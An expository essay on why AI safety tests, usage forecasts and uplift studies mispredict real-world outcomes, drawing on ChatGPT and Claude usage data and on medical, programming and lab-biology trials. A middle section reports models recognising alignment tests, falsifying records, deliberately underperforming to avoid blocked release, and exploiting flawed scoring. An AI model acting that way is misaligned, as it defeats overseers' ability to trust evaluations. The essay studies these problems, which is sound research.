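Testing changes a model's later behavior if the developer uses the results to train it. The developer is then trying to improve the model's real behavior by improving its score. Marketers and health campaigners face a similar problem when they try to change what people do by changing what they intend.

In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behavior with that of a control group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behavior changed by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the behavior than only about 64%. Intentions had less effect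 on behavior when people had little control over it or when it was the kind of thing they did out of habit.

Without random assignment, a correlation between intentions and behavior can exaggerate how much a change in intentions will change behavior. People who intend to exercise may exercise more partly because they are healthier or have more free time, and a campaign that strengthens other people's intentions does not give them better health or more time. Similarly, an AI test may rank existing models correctly, yet training a model to do better on it may change something that matters only in the test.

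GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on every part of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test where either model had any failures. The table compares those changes with the changes in real conversations, calculated from the rates Williams and colleagues published.

| Disallowed content | Change in test failures | Change in real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | −90% | −23% |
| Hate | −87% | −53% |
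| Non-violent wrongdoing | −53% | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | −49% | +26% |
| Sexual content | −41% | +67% |
| Violence | −37% | +1% |
| Harassment | −35% | −20% |
| Self-harm | −35% | −9% |

In all eight categories, the real rate either improved less than the test result or got worse. Some of the real changes are too small to mean much. The fall in self-harm, for instance, corresponds to a drop from about 11 replies to about 10 in a sample of 200,000. But the changes for hate and sexual content are much larger than chance would explain.

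The table cannot show whether training aimed at the test caused the mismatch. People may also have asked GPT-5.2 for different things. And OpenAI had picked the test prompts because earlier models failed on them, so a new model might improve more on those prompts than on ordinary ones. Whatever the reason, a developer who expected real misbehavior to fall in proportion to the change in the test score would have been too optimistic every time.

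A model can become more sensitive to alignment tests without anyone training it to pass them. OpenAI examined another of its models, o3, during a stage of training in which it was learning to solve difficult problems, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although the training included no alignment tests. Earlier research had found that these statements influenced how often o3 misbehaved.

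The later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. In one test that gave the model a strong incentive to falsify records, it took the misaligned action 95.2% of the time before this training but only 0.7% in the released version. The share of samples in which it reasoned about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the graders, and the two possibilities have very different implications for real use.

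Results on other tests improved less or got worse. When o3 faced an impossible coding task, reasoning about grading and oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's release, deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer who used only the test about falsified records would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

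Developers can add to the problem by turning each misbehavior they catch in real use into a new test and training the next model until it passes. This fixes the known cases, but OpenAI's researchers point out that it could also keep favoring models that misbehave only when they think nobody is watching.

One safeguard is to keep some tests out of training and make them look like ordinary work. Fable 5.2's results show why this resemblance matters. On the cheating benchmark that peralice helps run, it cheated in about 10% of runs overall and almost never in most environments, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, the model exploited them. Mythos 5.2, which only approved organizations can use, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2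 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so its good behavior in artificial tests calls for the same caution.

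## What people turn out to use AI systems for

Even when a model can't tell a test from ordinary work, the test covers only the situations the testers thought of. To forecast harm after release, a developer also has to predict the usage distribution, the *f(s)* in the formula for expected harm. People may find a popular use that nobody at the company imagined.

A developer who replaces a model in an existing product can assume that people will keep asking for roughly the same things. With a new kind of product, the developer has no earlier usage to go by and has to guess what people will ask for.

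### What OpenAI expected from GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. The company released the other three over the next nine months, from smallest to largest, while watching for misuse.

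OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse on public forums. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Developers had used GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar, write poetry and run games.

Finding so little misuse does not prove the fears were mistaken. The largest version became public only at the end of the nine months, and an intelligence agency would be unlikely to discuss its plans on an open forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by skilled groups. They also warned that an easy-to-use interface for producing text in bulk could let unskilled people cause harm, though they could not predict when one would appear. In June 2020, OpenAI itself began offering access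 to its models through an API, an interface for building applications.

According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3 by early 2022. It had originally designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content. It also encountered misuse that it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies.

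OpenAI's account does not show whether spam was more common than the disinformation the company had feared, because it gives no counts. Spam was not a complete surprise, since Solaiman and colleagues had already seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. The clearest error was in how much of the misuse OpenAI expected each kind to make up.

That error led to at least one safeguard that did little good. People in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the text its models could produce. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. It also found that academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw. Some left out erotic content, for example, which OpenAI had found to be correlated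 with misuse.

### What people ask chatbots for

Developers now have far better records of ordinary use. In 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published *How People Use ChatGPT*, then the largest study of ChatGPT conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports a sample of 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* notes that the study covers only consumer plans, and that automated tools classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them.

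A typical tool of this kind is another language model with a fixed instruction. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces one such instruction, which is to answer 1 if a message is probably part of someone's work and 0 if not. The instruction includes "Rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a 1 and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a 0.

Anthropic publishes similar studies of its Claude models. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* uses data from February 2026, a sample of one million conversations according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* covers spring 2026. The table lists some of their figures beside those from the ChatGPT study. Several of the ChatGPT figures come from a summary in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues,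 2026).

| Kind of use | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Work | about 30% | about 46% (February) |
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 11% (spring) |
| Writing | 23.9% | about a third (spring) |
| Coding | a relatively small share | 35% (February); about a sixth (spring) |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | – |

The rows overlap, since an email to a client counts as both work and writing. The work figure for Claude is everything except personal use and coursework. The two columns also measure different things, because the ChatGPT study classified what people asked for, while Anthropic's spring figures are based on what Claude produced. That may partly explain why coding appears to fall by half between February and spring. Another reason is that the spring figure leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which handles a growing share of programming.

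In 49% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, users ask for information or advice. In 40% they ask the model to produce something, and in the other 11% they do neither. Even at work, writing is the most common use, with 40% of requests, according to Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*. Programming is far from the main use, though HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* points out that someone who follows the news about coding agents might assume it is. Claude is used more for coding, so a developer who relied on these figures to plan its tests would write too few coding tasks.

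Early users can be a poor guide to later ones. Of the GPT-2 applications that OpenAI listed in 2019, an experimental system for answering medical questions came closest to practical guidance. Among ChatGPT users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and says its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work. A limited release to enthusiasts may therefore miss much of what the public will ask.

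Usage can also shift quickly. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes the change partly to school holidays and partly to new, more casual users. A forecast that repeated the November figures would have been wrong by 7 percentage points for each category. Personal use also rises from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common just before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May, and tests based on one week's conversations could miss seasonal peaks like this.

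### How reliable the categories are

The definition of a category can change its share of conversations. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used a classifier with a broad definition of work, which included job hunting, a PhD student's research and unpaid projects that might improve someone's earning potential, such as developing a game. A narrower definition would count some of those conversations as study or leisure.

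Classifiers also make mistakes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the earlier ChatGPT study, examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It compared a classifier's labels with those that people had given 194 conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.82 for separating work, coursework and personal use, but only 0.55 for separating asking, doing and expressing. When it labeled a conversation as expressing, which covers things like personal reflection and play, it was right 35% of the time.

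Classification errors distort estimates for small categories most. Suppose that 0.1% of messages concern self-harm, and that a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of other messages. In a sample of 100,000 messages, it will flag about 600, only 100 of them correctly. The developer will conclude that the topic is about six times as common as it is. A larger sample would not help, because the number of false flags would grow in proportion to the sample.

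Outsiders can rarely check these figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use and that public datasets skew toward casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's usage, but its own staff collected the data.

### What people report and what the logs record

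People's accounts of how they use AI may differ from the logs. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of 625 active ChatGPT users said that productivity was their most frequent use, while in the logs only about 30% of messages were related to work. The two figures are compatible, since planning a holiday might count as productivity but not as work, and the volunteers may not have been typical. The survey also asked only for the most frequent use. If everyone devoted 40% of their messages to productivity, 30% to curiosity and 30% to personal matters, they would all name productivity, though it would account for only 40% of messages.

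Anthropic has linked survey answers to logs for about 9,700 Claude users, sampling up to 20 sessions from each. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions were for management tasks, so managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things. A developer who wrote test items to match its customers' job titles would have included far too many management tasks.

The survey also asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The answers were consistently higher than the share of tasks in each occupation that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude. Anthropic concludes that people use AI for more tasks than its logs record. But the question was about what AI can do, and someone who has never asked it to write a performance review may still believe that it can. Anthropic mentions two other explanations, that not everyone does every task in an occupation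 and that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), although the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so in this case how people spend their time would have predicted their use of Claude better than what they consider important.

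That pattern may not hold for a competitor's product. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The two companies counted different units and used different categories, so it is hard to say how much use of their products really differs.

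Some tests rely on people's predictions of their own behavior. To write realistic requests for advice, Kempermann and colleagues asked regular users of language models, 100 per topic, to rank the personal details they would be most likely to mention. Including up to five of those details in the prompts did not fully close the gap between safety ratings made with and without knowledge of the user. But the rankings are stated intentions, and someone actually worried about a debt, for example, may disclose more or less than they expected.

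### Intending to use and expecting to use

Before a product exists, a developer can only ask people whether they will use it. Studies of technology adoption usually measure intentions, with questions such as "do you intend to" or "do you plan to". *Predicting consumers' trial/adoption of new technology* argues for measuring expectations instead, with questions such as "do you expect to" or "are you going to". In its example, a young scholar may well intend to publish in a leading journal without expecting to. An intention mainly reflects what a person wants, while an expectation should also allow for obstacles such as a lack of time, money or skill.

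The article pools ten studies in which researchers asked people both what they intended to do and what they expected to do, then recorded their behavior. Expectations correlated more strongly with behavior in every study, with an average correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.40 for intentions. Expectations therefore accounted for about 26% of the variation in behavior, and intentions for 16%. Two of the studies, both by Venkatesh and colleagues, concerned new technology in organizations. In the first, with 1,182 people, the correlations were 0.47 for expectations and 0.39 for intentions. In the second, with 321 people, they were 0.64 and 0.43.

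Expectations had a clear advantage when people could foresee obstacles. When they could not, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.34. That difference was not statistically significant, but only three small studies measured it. In an earlier review, Sheppard and colleagues had also found a modest advantage for expectations (0.57 against 0.49) but did not consider it reliable. The newer article attributes this to earlier researchers often mixing the two kinds of question.

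In the first of the two technology studies, a longer wait between the question and the behavior made expectations a better predictor of use and intentions a worse one. Experience with the technology had the opposite effects. This suggests that a developer should ask about expectations if an AI system is unfamiliar or months from release, and that asking about intentions may be enough for an upgrade to a familiar system.

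These studies predict whether people use a technology, not what they use it for, so neither question is enough to forecast a usage distribution. If 40% of people expect to use an assistant, its developer still doesn't know how many will ask it about medicines. People also predict their own use of unfamiliar products poorly.

### Why a small share can matter

Even a small percentage of users can be many people. If a system has a billion users and 0.1% of them ask it about self-harm, that is a million people.

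The log studies usually report shares of messages or conversations, and the same share can correspond to very different numbers of people. Suppose a billion users send an average of 20 messages a week, and 0.1% of the messages, or 20 million, concern self-harm. These could come from 20 million people sending one each or 200,000 people sending 100 each. In the first case the system needs to answer a single question well, while in the second it needs to behave well over long conversations with people who may rely on it emotionally.

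### Weighting a test suite

Developers often choose test items according to what they fear. Each item may be realistic and correctly graded, but an average over the whole suite can still be badly wrong. Take two invented models and a test suite that concentrates on political disinformation:

| Kind of request | Share of test items | Share of real requests | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
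| Political disinformation | 80% | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| Health advice | 15% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Ordinary writing | 5% | 89.9% | 0.5% | 1% |

Model A fails 8.3% of the test items and model B fails 4.4%, so A seems to fail almost twice as often. In real use, A fails on 0.66% of requests and B on 1.10%. Every failure rate in the table is correct, but the test suite overstates both models' overall failure rates and ranks the models in the wrong order.

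The developer can correct the average without writing new items by weighting each use's failure rate by its share of real requests. But this works only for uses the suite covers. If 2% of real requests turn out to be racist roleplay and no item covers it, the developer has no failure rate for that use.

A fake news story does more harm than a clumsy sentence, so a developer has good reason to weight test results by severity, but the developer still needs to know how often each kind of failure occurs in real use. Per 100,000 real requests, model A produces 10 disinformation failures and about 450 writing failures, while model B produces 5 and about 900. Choosing B prevents 5 disinformation failures but adds about 450 writing failures. B is therefore the safer model only if a disinformation failure does more than about 90 times as much harm as a writing failure. The developer may believe that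 it does, but the suite's average does not show that the choice depends on this assumption.

Severity is also a reason to include many disinformation items, because a developer needs an accurate failure rate for the most harmful requests. The developer can write 800 such items to measure that rate precisely, then weight the result in the final score by how often such requests occur and how much harm a failure does, rather than by the number of items.

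The severity of harm depends on who is asking as well as on the topic. When Kempermann and colleagues gave their judge model the profile of a moderately vulnerable user, it rated health answers about one point lower on the seven-point scale than without one, while its ratings of financial answers stayed roughly the same. Usage data that records only topics would not show this difference.

Weighting requests by the harm in each answer could also miss how people approach the system. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a survey of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached Claude tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. Some effects may not come from any particular kind of request. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the two-week group became less lonely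 relative to the one-day group. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break some turned to other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A developer using this weighting would probably have given those tasks a weight close to zero.

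## How people perform with an AI system, compared with forecasts and tests of the AI alone

A developer who knows what people will ask an AI system doesn't necessarily know what they will achieve with it. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's rash has to describe it well, pick out the right suggestion from several, and then act on it, and the chatbot's score on a medical exam doesn't measure whether the parent can do any of this.

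### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems on its own, and people using it solve 50%. If those people would have solved 10% without the model, they solve five times as many with it, but if they would have solved 50% anyway, it has not helped them, despite solving 90% on its own.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore recommends giving the same tasks to people alone, to the model alone, and to people with the model. It defines two ratios:

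**uplift = people with AI ÷ people alone**

**synergy = people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone**

In the example, uplift is either 5 or 1, but synergy is 0.56 in both cases. A synergy below 1 means that either the person or the model would have done better without the other. The people working alone should have the search engines and reference works they normally use, or the measured uplift will include help that the internet also provides.

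The uplift ratio is hard to interpret when few people succeed alone. If nobody does, the ratio becomes infinite, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But in a small study, this can happen by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a group of 20 will succeed alone.

Some developers compare their model with another model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They used either Kimi K3, a Chinese model, or an unreleased version of Reflection's own model, Beam. This is a sensible way to measure what Beam would add for someone who can already use Kimi K3, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. Reflection cited the small sample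 and an outlier, and said it could only conclude that neither model gives novices material help. But a small sample makes the result uncertain, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

### Medical advice

The best-known medical study of this kind is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

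When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did not do measurably better than the control group on either task.

The models' replies included a relevant condition in most conversations. But users often left out important details, and they did not reliably pick the right suggestion when they got one. Participants were also only imagining their illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read the answer carefully.

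Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper test in which a language model played the user. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than real users did, and their results poorly predicted how well real people did with each model. In the Stanford test with 800 real users, simulated users also failed to reproduce the variety of answers that people received.

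*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which studied simulated participants in trials of behavioral programs, suggests more generally that imitating what people do is different from predicting how they will respond to a change. Suppose 50% of people get vaccinated without a reminder and 55% with one. A simulation that predicts 52% for both groups is within 3 points of each true figure, but it would lead a health service to conclude that reminders don't work. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot helps patients needs to predict that kind of difference accurately.

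Newer models do much better on medical tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. This format is closer to medical practice than an exam that provides all the facts, but the study tested the AI and the physicians separately, and with simulated patients. It therefore does not show how accurate a physician would be with the system's help, or how well the system would cope with a real patient who forgets to mention a medicine.

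In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the project. Some clinicians had a tool, built on GPT-4o, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. How patients said they felt afterward did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two groups.

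GPT-4o helped trained clinicians in Nairobi but not the public in Bean and colleagues' trial. One likely reason is that the tool read the clinicians' notes and flagged problems, so they did not have to know what to ask. They could also judge whether a warning made sense. Both studies used models from 2024, so neither shows how patients would fare with a chatbot from 2026.

### Programming

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 to measure how AI tools affected the speed of experienced programmers. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated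 coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Every group expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The slowdown may have been small (the 95% confidence interval is 2% to 39%), but even a small one contradicts the forecasts. Earlier experiments may have encouraged the optimism. In one, AI made people 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Becker and colleagues' developers were working on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked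 their detailed knowledge of that code.

The developers still believed afterward that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A company that surveyed its users after a limited release would have gotten almost the same wrong answer as one that surveyed them beforehand.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the original developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero change, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these estimates.

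One reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. If AI halved the time for a third of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, and the developer submitted only the rest, the experiment would show no speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people more selective. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, so it was hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR considers the data unreliable and is changing its methods.

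METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, but the researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain in productivity is much lower.

Estimates of the time AI saves can be too high because people do different work when AI makes some of it easy. METR (2026) gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive display for their data. Building it by hand might have taken days, but without AI they might never have built it, so counting those days as saved overstates what they gained. METR's survey of 349 technical workers therefore asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. This is a better question, but the answers still depend on people's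 own judgment, which was badly wrong in the 2025 trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more recent approach. METR gave all participants the same task, making a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. However, the result measures only how much better the newer model was than the older one. The study was also a pilot with a single task, and people who work 1.8 times as fast on that task would not necessarily finish a whole research project that much sooner.

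AI tools can also speed up coding more than they increase the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the tools increased developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. A company could therefore report a large effect or hardly any, depending on which of these figures it used to measure uplift.

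In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found one reason for this in data from 718 companies. Programmers usually check each other's changes before adding them to a product. After companies adopted AI agents, these reviews took longer, included more comments, and more often led to revisions. A team that writes code twice as fast but can only review it at the old speed will soon be finishing work no faster than before.

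In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published in July 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. However, Becker and colleagues had warned that developers can raise this count by splitting one change into several, and an order to double output gives them a strong reason to do so.

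### Laboratory biology

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own fields. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out from their tests that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

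In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether that ability would carry over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

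*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the results were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives each group's median forecast for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

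| Estimate | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five of the 76 people in the internet group and four of the 77 in the AI group completed the core tasks. The forecast of 12% for the internet group was reasonable, because a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecast of 27% for the AI group was too high, because a true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes about one time in a million. The forecasters' main mistake was therefore to overestimate how much AI would help, rather than to misjudge how hard the tasks were.

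But the trial had too few successes to rule out that AI made a difference. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group did better on most of the intermediate steps, and 68.8% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results for all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

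The virologists also did better when judged against the pooled estimate. They overestimated the success rates by more than anyone else, but their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply a factor of 2. The groups were small, so this could be chance, but it suggests that which group forecasts best depends on whether a developer wants to know the success rate or the uplift.

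Participants who had the AI thought it less helpful in the eighth week of the trial than in the second, while those who did not have it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. A benchmark gives the model a clear question written by an expert, but these novices often didn't know what to ask or whether the answer was right.

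Results on computer-based tasks were very different from those in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve them. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Both trials used models from the same generation, so better AI can't explain the difference.

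Part of the difference is probably that laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes the same pattern among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Another part is the choice of problems, since Zhang and colleagues took most of theirs from existing benchmarks, on which the models already did well. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices would sometimes have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged, which is impossible when the task is to work with living cells.

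### Whether the errors run in one direction

Most of the expectations in these studies were too high. The medical models scored better on their own than members of the public did when using them, and nearly everyone who forecast the results of the 2025 programming trial or the laboratory trial overestimated the benefit of AI. Purchase intentions are also usually higher than actual purchases.

It would be hard to find a conversion rate, like the ones marketers use, between a model's score alone and the score of people using it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people using the models scored at most 36% as high as the models alone at naming a condition, but up to 79% as high at choosing what to do. The participants, models and medical situations were the same for both questions. A developer who applied the first ratio to the models' score on the second question would have forecast that about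 20% of people would choose the right action, about half the true figure.

Forecasts, experiments and benchmarks can also underestimate performance. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. METR's second programming experiment probably underestimated the speedup. A single-question benchmark can underestimate how useful a model is to someone who has hours to ask follow-up questions. Trials with surprising results also attract more attention than trials that confirm expectations, which may make forecasters seem less accurate than they are.

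If tests consistently overestimate how much a model helps people, the consequences depend on how it is used. A medical chatbot will do less good than its developer hopes, while a model that seems likely to help would-be terrorists will be less dangerous than feared. A developer who lowers every forecast of uplift will therefore be more cautious about the chatbot and less cautious about the risk of terrorism.

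The two mistakes also have very different consequences, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that trials of dangerous abilities have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also recommends that researchers who want to report no effect show that the true effect is too small to worry about, rather than only that they found no statistically significant difference. The laboratory trial comes close to meeting this standard if the smallest worrying effect is a fivefold increase, the paper's example, because the trial's pooled range ends at 2.62. It falls well short if a doubling is enough to worry about.

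### What an old null result says about a new model

Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to an organizer's account published by METR (2026). By the time Hong and colleagues reported their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Whether the result still applied depended on why the novices had failed. A better chatbot might help if the tested models had given them bad advice, but it might not help much if they lacked practical skill.

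Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those, so poor practical skill may not explain all the failures. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41%.

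The 29 may have been more careful in general, in which case better advice would not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but nobody can tell how much from transcripts alone, because the new models were answering old questions and a novice who gets better advice at one step may get stuck at the next.

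METR's programming results also changed quickly, from a measured slowdown to a suspected speedup in about a year. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found that scores rose sharply when researchers reran tests of AI's research ability on later models, and concluded that an older model's score is a poor guide to a newer model's. Researchers may be more likely to repeat a test when they expect progress, so the average gain could be smaller than it looks.

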